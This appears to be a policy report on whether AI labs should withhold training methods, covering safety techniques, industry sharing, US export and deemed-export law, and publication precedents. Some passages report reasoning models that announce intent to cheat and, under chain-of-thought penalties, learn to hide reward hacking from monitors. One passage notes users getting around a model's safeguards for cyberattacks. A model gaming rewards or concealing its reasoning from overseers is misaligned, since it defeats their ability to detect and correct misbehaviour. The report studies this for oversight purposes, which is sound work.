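The table leaves out the newcomer's effect on the chance of a pause, which matters most to people who think the leaders are already dangerous. Suppose each of the three leaders has a 50% chance of a fatal error, the newcomer has a 10% chance, and a pause would prevent all of these errors. If the chance of a pause is 30% with or without the newcomer, the newcomer raises the overall risk only from 61.3% to 62.1%. If its arrival also cuts the chance of a pause from 30% to 20%, the risk rises to 71%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the lower chance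 of stopping the three leaders.

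## Whether withholding capability methods also withholds safety techniques

A laboratory that stops publishing its training methods may also stop publishing techniques that make models safer. Less cautious developers that would have used those techniques may then be more likely to make a fatal error. How much secrecy increases this risk depends on whether laboratories can publish safety techniques separately from training methods and whether other developers would use them.

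### Methods that raise capability, reduce danger or do both

Some training methods do almost nothing for safety. DeepSeek's compressed attention, for example, makes a model cheaper to run but no easier to control. Removing documents about weapons from the training data mainly reduces danger. Several widely used methods improve both capability and safety, because a model that understands what people want is usually safer and more useful.

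| Method | Effect on danger | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention | None directly | Lower running costs |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The model follows people's intentions more often | Much more useful answers |
| Training on written principles | Similar, with fewer human ratings | Better answers to open-ended questions |
| Filtering pretraining data | The model knows less about dangerous subjects | Some loss where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap |
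| Keeping reasoning readable | The developer can notice misbehaviour | Little direct effect |

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it, and a system trained on a poor formula may pursue the wrong goal. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn from human comparisons instead. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better, about 900 times in total.

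Developers apply the method to language models in three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the scores imply a probability:

   chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. As in GRPO, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, since it could otherwise learn strange answers that the reward model overrates.

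In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On that test, a technique developed for alignment made more difference than a hundredfold increase in size. Later that year OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. If OpenAI had kept the technique secret because it made models more capable, other developers would have had to find their own way of teaching models to refuse dangerous requests. By publishing it, OpenAI also showed rivals how to make a popular chatbot.

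There is stronger evidence that RLHF makes models more capable than that it protects against a fatal error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) notes that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. People can't penalise a mistake they don't notice, so RLHF also favours answers that only look right. This problem gets worse as models take on work that people struggle to check.

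### Written principles, filtered data and readable reasoning

Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaces many of the human ratings with written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits them better, and the developer trains the reward model on those judgements. Publishing the principles tells other developers little about how to build a capable model, but publishing the rest of the procedure tells them more, because it is also a cheap way to produce post-training data.

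Filtering training data is easier to separate from capability methods. A laboratory could publish its list of excluded topics and the software that finds them without describing the rest of its data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It also seems to last longer in open-weight models than "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge after training. Researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. But filtering mainly prevents misuse, and it can drive away customers because, for example, a model that knows less about software flaws is less useful to ordinary programmers as well as to attackers.

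Readable reasoning is more relevant to a fatal error, because a developer can monitor it during training, before any customer has access. In 2025 OpenAI reported that reasoning models often state that they intend to cheat, in some cases writing "Let's hack", and that a second model can flag this. It also found that strong supervision of this reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. The safety method is therefore mostly restraint, in that developers read the reasoning but don't use it to calculate the reward.

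### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) explains why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives figures from a case where it did so by accident. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, or earning rewards through shortcuts, but Google had also applied it to the reasoning.

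Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

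Hacking probably increased during the run, although judging by the model's words would have suggested that it had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 46 of those 126 unmentioned, up from 11, and discussed the other 80, down from 89. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed hacks. It suggests that the model mostly learned to avoid certain words, but also to hide some of its shortcuts completely.

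In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's references to hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start. This makes the penalty the most likely cause. But the evidence comes from one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized one.

### What another developer needs to know

Another developer can use Google's lesson without knowing how Google trains Gemini. It needs to know that rewards should not depend on the reasoning, and to have a training system that can separate the reasoning from the answer. The disclosure also reveals that Google penalises reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but that would surprise few readers of DeepSeek's R1 paper.

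The checks are simple too. After the same kind of error affected about 8% of Anthropic's training episodes, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, suggested inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system receives. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or over 99.9%. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier Anthropic error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

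Judging how much damage an error has done is harder. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It saw no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed, and concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused.

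The remaining doubt was partly about scale. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, but OpenAI did not publish the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. The review gave ten trillion tokens as a guess. At that size, if seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score in 1% of the affected attempts, about 1.5 billion tokens would have put pressure on the model to change its reasoning. With the same percentages, a run a thousandth of the size would have had only 1.5 million such tokens.

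OpenAI partly avoided this problem by publishing a comparison instead of a total. It had tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and it stated that all but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models. It also showed Redwood Research a draft and answered the reviewers' most important questions in the published version. So a laboratory can share a safety warning without revealing its training methods, but outsiders may need some commercially sensitive details to check its claim that a particular model is safe.

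Less cautious developers may also need to know which models had the error. Redwood Research warns that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit reasoning that hides problems. The warning is about models from the same company, but a rival's model distilled from one of them could inherit the same reasoning.

### Whether other developers use published safety methods

Chinese developers have adopted several safety methods from published work. DeepSeek's V3 report describes using constitutional AI for questions whose answers can't be checked automatically, with V3's own votes as the feedback. Moonshot's Kimi K2 compared its own answers against written standards, some describing the assistant's basic values and others meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot also used one model to invent jailbreaks for testing K2 and another to judge whether they worked. Alibaba listed harmlessness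 among the qualities Qwen2.5's reward model should measure. Open-source groups have released datasets, code and recipes for RLHF, according to Bengio and colleagues, so developers can easily learn to use it.

Developers seem keener to adopt safety techniques that also improve the product. DeepSeek credited constitutional AI with much better results in subjective evaluations, which is a commercial benefit. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, and customers want that protection when they use a model as an agent. But neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused the practical hacking tasks in government tests. These companies had clearly heard of training models to refuse, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the difference.

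Knowledge may have mattered more for keeping a model's reasoning readable. In R1's last training stage, DeepSeek scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmlessness. R1 came out in January 2025, about two months before OpenAI published its warning against this kind of supervision, so DeepSeek may not have known about the risk.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have no such excuse. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, long after publishing its own warning against this and despite a policy forbidding it. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority, while a technical fault affected three later models. A developer can therefore know about a safety method and want to use it, but still fail to apply it. Working software would help more than another warning. OpenAI found its errors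 with a new automated system, and a rival could probably use a similar one without learning much about how OpenAI trains its models.

Competition may also lead a developer to weaken a safety method it understands well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. If hidden reasoning makes a model faster or more capable, a company that keeps its model's reasoning visible may fall behind.

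A developer's response to publication can sometimes help distinguish these explanations. If the developer adopts a cheap method soon after learning about it, it probably lacked the knowledge. A developer that ignores the method for years probably lacks the incentive, and a law or pressure from customers is more likely to help than another paper.

### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

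*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) provides a framework for deciding whether publication does more good than harm. It compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who protect against misuse.

- Would each side have the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it independently?
- Can each side understand the research and apply it?
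- Would publication bring in more people to look for a defence?
- Does an effective defence exist, and how hard is it to put in place everywhere?

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the research but not to have discovered it themselves. By contrast, *Distillation of The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, an online summary, suggests that states may gain little from published AI research because they can get the knowledge in other ways.

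Computer security researchers often publish software flaws so that the software's maker can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume publication will help defenders as much in their field. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers, but there is no similar fix for human gullibility when a model makes fraud easier. They also point out that researchers can describe a result and leave out the parts that mostly help attackers.

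The framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, though an appendix extends it to incautious use. The comparison changes when the harm would come from a fatal error, because the developer that gains a dangerous capability may also be the one that needs the safety technique. Unlike an attacker, who has no use for a method that makes attacks harder, a careless developer has a reason to use the technique because it doesn't want to lose control of its own system.

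Suppose a newcomer has a 50% chance of building a dangerous system, and a 10% chance of a fatal error if it builds one. Its overall risk is 5%. A laboratory is considering whether to publish a paper with a capability method, which would make the newcomer more likely to build the system, and a safety technique, which would halve the chance of an error if the newcomer used it. The risk after publication would be:

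chance of building the system × (10% − 5% × chance of using the safety technique)

The table shows how likely the newcomer must be to use the technique if publishing it is to leave the newcomer's overall risk at 5%. The percentages are invented.

| Chance of building the system after publication | Chance of using the technique needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 55% | 18% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 75% |
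| 100% | 100% |

If the capability method helps the newcomer only a little, publishing both can reduce risk even when the newcomer will probably ignore the safety technique. If the method makes the newcomer certain to build the system, publishing both can't reduce the risk from the newcomer. Publishing the safety technique alone leaves the chance that the newcomer builds the system at 50%, so any chance that the newcomer adopts it reduces the expected risk. The calculation leaves out other developers, which might also use the technique.

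### Publishing part of the work, or publishing it later

Publishing a warning like Google's without the recipe gives other developers most of the benefit. The same is true of many tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced evaluations of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and other developers can adapt them to their own models. Partial publication works less well for RLHF or constitutional AI, because the instructions for making a model safer are largely the same as those for making it more useful.

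Delaying publication makes more sense for capability methods than for safety warnings. A six-month delay in publishing a technique that makes training cheaper slows rivals, but others may repeat a mistake if a warning about it is held back for as long. A company with a fixed embargo, such as Google DeepMind, could publish safety findings immediately and hold back the rest.

A laboratory could also share its findings only with chosen recipients, but ordinary scientific publishing doesn't allow this. Shevlane uses the term "knowledge-control regime" for the rules and customs that determine who may see, use and pass on knowledge. Researchers who publish a conference paper can expect others to cite them but can't stop anyone from using their ideas. Selective sharing needs different rules, such as a contract that limits what recipients may do with the information.

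### Sharing among selected laboratories

The main arrangement of this kind is run by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum's website records that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange three kinds of information:

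- vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as particular groups of attackers and their methods
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, including the ability to act autonomously

Most of the examples concern attacks and misuse. A training mistake like Google's could count as a weakness, but the agreement does not mention safer training methods as a separate category. Members may share such methods informally, and outsiders might not know.

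On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. FDD (2026), an American think tank, called this a strong first step and asked for more explicit government oversight. This cooperation protects the companies' capabilities but does not spread safety techniques to the developers they are trying to keep out.

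The founders and the two companies that joined in 2024 do not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Several of the companies with the weakest safety grades are therefore outside the arrangement. A small group makes it easier to trust members with sensitive details, but the information then goes mostly to companies that already have large safety teams.

### Sharing with and between governments

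A developer can also inform a government privately. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes how a company might voluntarily tell an agency about a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its own attempts to attack a model. The Forum calls for clearer rules and protections to encourage such reports. A government could then warn other developers without naming the company or revealing its training methods, though a voluntary system depends on companies choosing to report bad news.

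Governments already cooperate to some extent. For example, Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3. But the United States and China, which have the most capable developers, did not sign the Paris Call, so they have not promised to send each other the incident alerts it provides for.

Public scientific reports spread safety methods more widely. The expert panel for Bengio and colleagues' update includes representatives from 30 countries, and two Tsinghua University professors are among its senior advisers. The update gives Chinese and Western specialists a shared account of published safety methods. But it synthesizes existing research, so it can't pass on a technique that a laboratory has kept to itself.

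## Export controls and deemed-export rules for training know-how

A laboratory that keeps a training method secret may also have legal duties about who can see it. US export law covers technical information as well as goods, and it can apply to a conversation inside an American office. The law treats chips, model weights and know-how very differently.

| What changes hands | Position under US export rules in December 2026 |
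|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Sales to China need a licence, and so do sales to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
| Secret model weights | No general control, though the government has imposed one on named models |
| Unpublished training know-how | The rules apply, but most of it probably needs no licence unless the recipient is blacklisted |
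| Published training know-how | The rules do not apply |

### When know-how needs a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for related work such as repairing it. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), quotes a note that the information can take any form, including formulae, diagrams and speech.

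The regulations cover almost everything in the United States and everything of American origin elsewhere, but whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the Commerce Control List, which names sensitive items and the reasons for controlling them. The regulations' *General Technology Note*, which the University of Washington reproduces, also controls know-how "required" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Items that are covered but not listed are known as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most places without a licence.

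A laboratory therefore has to answer three questions about a training method.

1. Do the regulations cover the information at all?
2. Has someone exported it, and to which country?
3. Does the list, the recipient, the intended use or a direct order from BIS create a need for a licence?

The list includes know-how for making advanced chips. In a rule on quantum computers, aerospace and chip production, BIS also restricted the release of some listed know-how to foreign nationals. But the list has no general entry for methods of training AI models. The nearest precedent is a narrow one from January 2020, when BIS temporarily listed software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. That listing shows that BIS can control training tools.

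### How publication removes control

Unclassified information is outside the regulations once anyone can get it and pass it on freely. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR's unofficial but continuously updated online copy, lists library collections, open conferences and public websites as ways to publish. It also covers a manuscript that the writer sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers, in the United States or abroad, intending to make it public if accepted. The text doesn't require anyone to ask the government first. The main exceptions are encryption software and computer files for making guns.

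A second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Both companies and universities can qualify. But results become subject to control once a researcher or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

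Export law therefore places fewer duties on a laboratory that publishes a powerful method than on one that withholds it. A company that withholds a method for safety reasons has to consider which of its foreign employees may read it, but would no longer have to consider export law if it posted the method online. If BIS added training methods to the control list, some companies might publish minor techniques to avoid applying for licences.

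The regulations exclude research intended for publication, even if publication is briefly delayed to protect a patent or to let a sponsor check that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets. A six-month embargo for competitive reasons, like Google DeepMind's, fits neither case, so the regulations probably cover the method until it is published. Research still counts as intended for publication if it is released in line with a voluntary review by the US government, so a laboratory could ask officials to check a paper for dangerous details without losing the exclusion.

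Researchers can still have other obligations after a paper is published. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave the example of a paper funded by an Energy Department grant that required clearance before publication. The export rules did not apply to the paper, but a researcher who published it without clearance could face penalties under other laws.

### Deemed exports

US export regulations cover sending technology abroad and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which they call a deemed export. The term "foreign person" excludes American citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status. A Chinese engineer with a US green card can therefore read the same material as an American colleague.

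For everyone else, nationality under the law depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A Chinese citizen on a temporary US work visa counts as Chinese, however long they have lived in the country.

Controlled technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or receives it in speech or writing. Permission to open a folder is therefore not a release by itself. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so it treats running a compiled training program differently from reading its source code. BIS defines passwords and decryption keys as "access information". Giving them to someone, knowing that person will use them to open controlled technology, requires the same authorization as giving that person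 the technology.

People have gone to prison for violating similar rules on military technology. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, was sentenced to four years in 2009 after giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from a US Air Force drone project.

### Three cases

If an American laboratory posts a new reinforcement learning method on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, anyone can download it. The contents therefore count as published, and the export regulations no longer cover them, even if the method would greatly help a Chinese competitor. The regulations also don't cover training code that the laboratory posts with the paper, unless it falls under an exception such as the one for encryption.

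The exclusion covers only what the laboratory has made public. If an engineer in Beijing emails to ask which settings failed, and a researcher answers from unpublished notes, the answer is a new export. Some of the most useful tacit knowledge therefore remains subject to export controls after publication.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a training method secret, and an employee who is a Chinese national on a work visa reads the source code at its San Francisco office. The regulations cover the code because it is in the United States and the laboratory treats it as proprietary, so reading it is a deemed export to China.

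The employee still probably needs no licence. The control list doesn't include general training methods, so ordinary training code is most likely EAR99. That changes if the files also contain listed know-how, such as how to design an advanced chip, or if BIS has told the company that it needs a licence for that code.

An engineer in California explains the same secret method to colleagues in London by video call. Because the explanation crosses a border, it is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom. If one of the colleagues is a Chinese citizen without British residency, releasing the method to that person counts as a deemed reexport to China, though exceptions cover many regular employees. Again, an unlisted method probably needs no licence.

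The same call to engineers at Z.ai would need a licence, because the US government put the company on its Entity List in January 2025. This blacklist requires a licence for anything the regulations cover, including EAR99 know-how, and officials normally refuse one to Z.ai. The American engineer could freely send Z.ai a published paper about the method but could not lawfully explain an unpublished version without a licence. DeepSeek or Moonshot could receive the same explanation if neither they nor their engineers were on a blacklist, because the method itself isn't listed and the restriction depends largely on the recipient.

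### Where classification is uncertain

Frontier training mixes general methods with knowledge of particular chips. The control list covers technology for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, so it might cover detailed instructions for linking or programming thousands of chips. But the regulations define "use" as all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Instructions for running a training job may cover only operation, and so may not meet that definition. A company can ask BIS for a ruling, but it would have to describe the method.

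A model's answers can also contain controlled information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that whether they do must be judged case by case, and that the risk is greatest when staff test unreleased models on weapons or cyberattacks. An employee could receive controlled know-how from a model even if it appeared in none of the company's files. Some weapons-related answers could fall under the State Department's stricter arms rules, which set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Those rules exclude general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, as Berkeley Lab explains.

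Lawyers' summaries don't always make clear whether the rules cover training know-how. In April 2026, the law firm Buchalter (2026) warned that giving a foreign employee "certain AI model training parameters" may require government permission. "Parameters" usually means weights, but a reader could take the phrase to mean training settings. At the time, the regulations still contained a control on weights that the government had stopped enforcing.

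### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, introduced a control on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It required a licence to send them to any country. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that officials would normally have approved exports to a group of allied countries and refused them elsewhere. The control covered the finished weights, so it would not have stopped a company from explaining how it trained the model.

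Published open weights were exempt. So were secret models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, which meant that the control would have loosened as open models improved. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a further test for companies that took an open model and trained it more in secret. The control applied only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of the total. For an open model that had used 10²⁶ operations, the extra training, x, would have had to satisfy:

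x > 0.25 × (10²⁶ + x), so x > 3.3 × 10²⁵

A Chinese company could have trained such a model further, using almost a third as much compute as the original training, and kept the result secret without being subject to the control.

The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from Congress's spending watchdog, GAO, found that the rule was still legally in force and that Commerce should have reported the non-enforcement decision to Congress. BIS formally withdrew the rule on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the list entry for weights.

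On June 12, 2026, BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including people in the United States. The government acted after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, and reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too.

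BIS lifted the order on June 30. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the lost access. BIS could probably issue a similar order about a secret training method, since the regulations already cover unpublished know-how. It would have much less basis for doing so once a laboratory had published the method.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas computing power

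Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this by requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips.

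The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Sites that share work as one system count together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing a training run among several buildings.

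Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions.

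The rule doesn't restrict publishing training methods, but those methods affect how well it works. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, then in four years the same 760 chips could train, in about a month and a half, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Keeping the methods secret would make the chip controls more effective by slowing that fall, at least for companies that couldn't find the methods elsewhere.

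The US has also both loosened and tightened its chip policy. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. In May, BIS guidance (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies even when their offices are elsewhere.

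Early signs suggest the November rule is reducing demand. The Business Times reported within a week that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though other causes may have contributed. Smuggling remains a problem for any chip control. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

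### Bills and proposals

The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls directly to remote access to computing power. Senate proposals, which also concern computing power, would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China and have Commerce track the chips, according to Tang.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would restrict the sharing of knowledge much more tightly. It would ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China and stop Americans from doing AI research with many Chinese organisations. The bill has not become law.

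Proposals on distillation and training data mostly rely on existing powers. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk supports sanctions for fraud but considers a ban on distillation itself unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Dagher argues that officials could use existing law to stop American companies from selling custom training data to Chinese laboratories. The publication exclusion would be a smaller obstacle to such a restriction, because the sellers build this data privately for paying customers.

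### China's own controls

China also restricts exports of know-how. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added systems that recommend content by analysing personal data, along with some technologies for interacting with AI. Observers widely read the change as a way for Beijing to block a sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

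China's licensing system covers sales of patents and secret know-how, technical services and transfers through investment. For restricted technology, a company generally needs preliminary approval before it negotiates in detail, and a licence once it has a contract. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, complied with the export rules. A Chinese company may therefore need permission to transfer know-how even to a company that is acquiring it.

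China has also put pressure on individual AI workers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Other reports that year said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Unlike American deemed-export law, which restricts what foreign employees may learn, travel limits restrict the movement of people who already have the knowledge. They also affect tacit knowledge, which is hard to identify with list-based controls.

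Neither approach has stopped Chinese companies from publishing. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released detailed training recipes since these restrictions began, so Beijing evidently either thinks the benefits outweigh the loss of secrecy or doesn't consider the papers sensitive. American companies can use these recipes without a licence from either government.

### The cost to laboratories with foreign staff

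Stricter controls on know-how would affect a large part of the American AI workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A separate survey found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers worked at American institutions. If both figures describe the same group, about 27% of the researchers publishing at those conferences were educated in China and worked at American institutions. Many may now be US citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule would not affect.

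If BIS listed training methods, a laboratory would need a separate licence for each affected employee and would have to keep that person away from the controlled work until the licence was granted. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A researcher who couldn't work on the main model might join a Chinese company instead and bring years of tacit knowledge. The rule could then give less cautious developers more know-how than a paper would.

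*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends a narrower approach, which defence and chip companies already use. A laboratory would write a technology control plan that limits each employee's access according to the harm that access could cause. Most staff would need only a basic check, while the few who can copy raw weights or switch off safeguards would face detailed vetting. Because a model can produce controlled information on request, the laboratory would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. California law can make vetting difficult because it gives employees a right to see some background reports.

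Even a careful plan depends on honest people. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but nobody inspects private conversations or what employees remember. Deemed-export rules can deter companies from sharing know-how carelessly and allow prosecutors to bring charges after a deliberate transfer. They are unlikely to stop a determined employee, and they have no effect on a foreign team that finds the same method independently.

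### Free speech and encryption source code

A government that wanted to stop a laboratory from publishing a method would need a different kind of power. A prior restraint is an order or licensing system that blocks speech in advance, and the First Amendment makes it very hard to justify. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, although the government argued that publication would harm national security.

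The closest technical precedent is encryption. In the early 1990s, US export rules classified strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method as a paper and source code, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on scientific expression. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. A second appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether the remaining restrictions were justified.

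According to BIS, US export regulations do not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they do cover an electronic copy of the same code unless it meets the conditions for publicly available software. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program, exploited this difference in the 1990s by printing its source code in books, which volunteers abroad scanned and turned back into a working program.

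A licence requirement for AI training papers would probably face the same objection that Bernstein raised, since researchers use both prose and code to explain their ideas. The government would have a better chance of defending limits on private transfers of secret code to a blacklisted company, because those limits leave everyone free to publish.

### The *Progressive* case

An American court once blocked a technical article because it might help other countries build a dangerous technology. In March 1979 the government sued *The Progressive* to stop it from printing Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities, without access to secret documents.

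Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a construction manual, but he temporarily banned its publication because it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He wrote that a mistake could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". His reasoning resembles the case for withholding training methods, in that he feared helping capable states build sooner what they might eventually have built anyway.

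The ban lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional, so the case is weak authority for another ban. It also shows that a court order against one publisher does little to protect a secret that others can work out.

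A ban on an AI paper would be harder to defend. Warren could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricts information about nuclear weapon design, and nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. Congress has passed no similar law for AI training methods, and experts disagree about whether a given method would make a catastrophe more likely.

The government has more control over methods it pays for or classifies. The publication exclusion covers only unclassified information, and a secrecy order on a patent application can keep an invention out of public records. The government could therefore bar a laboratory from publishing a training method developed under a classified military contract, while another laboratory that developed the same method with private money would remain free to post it online.
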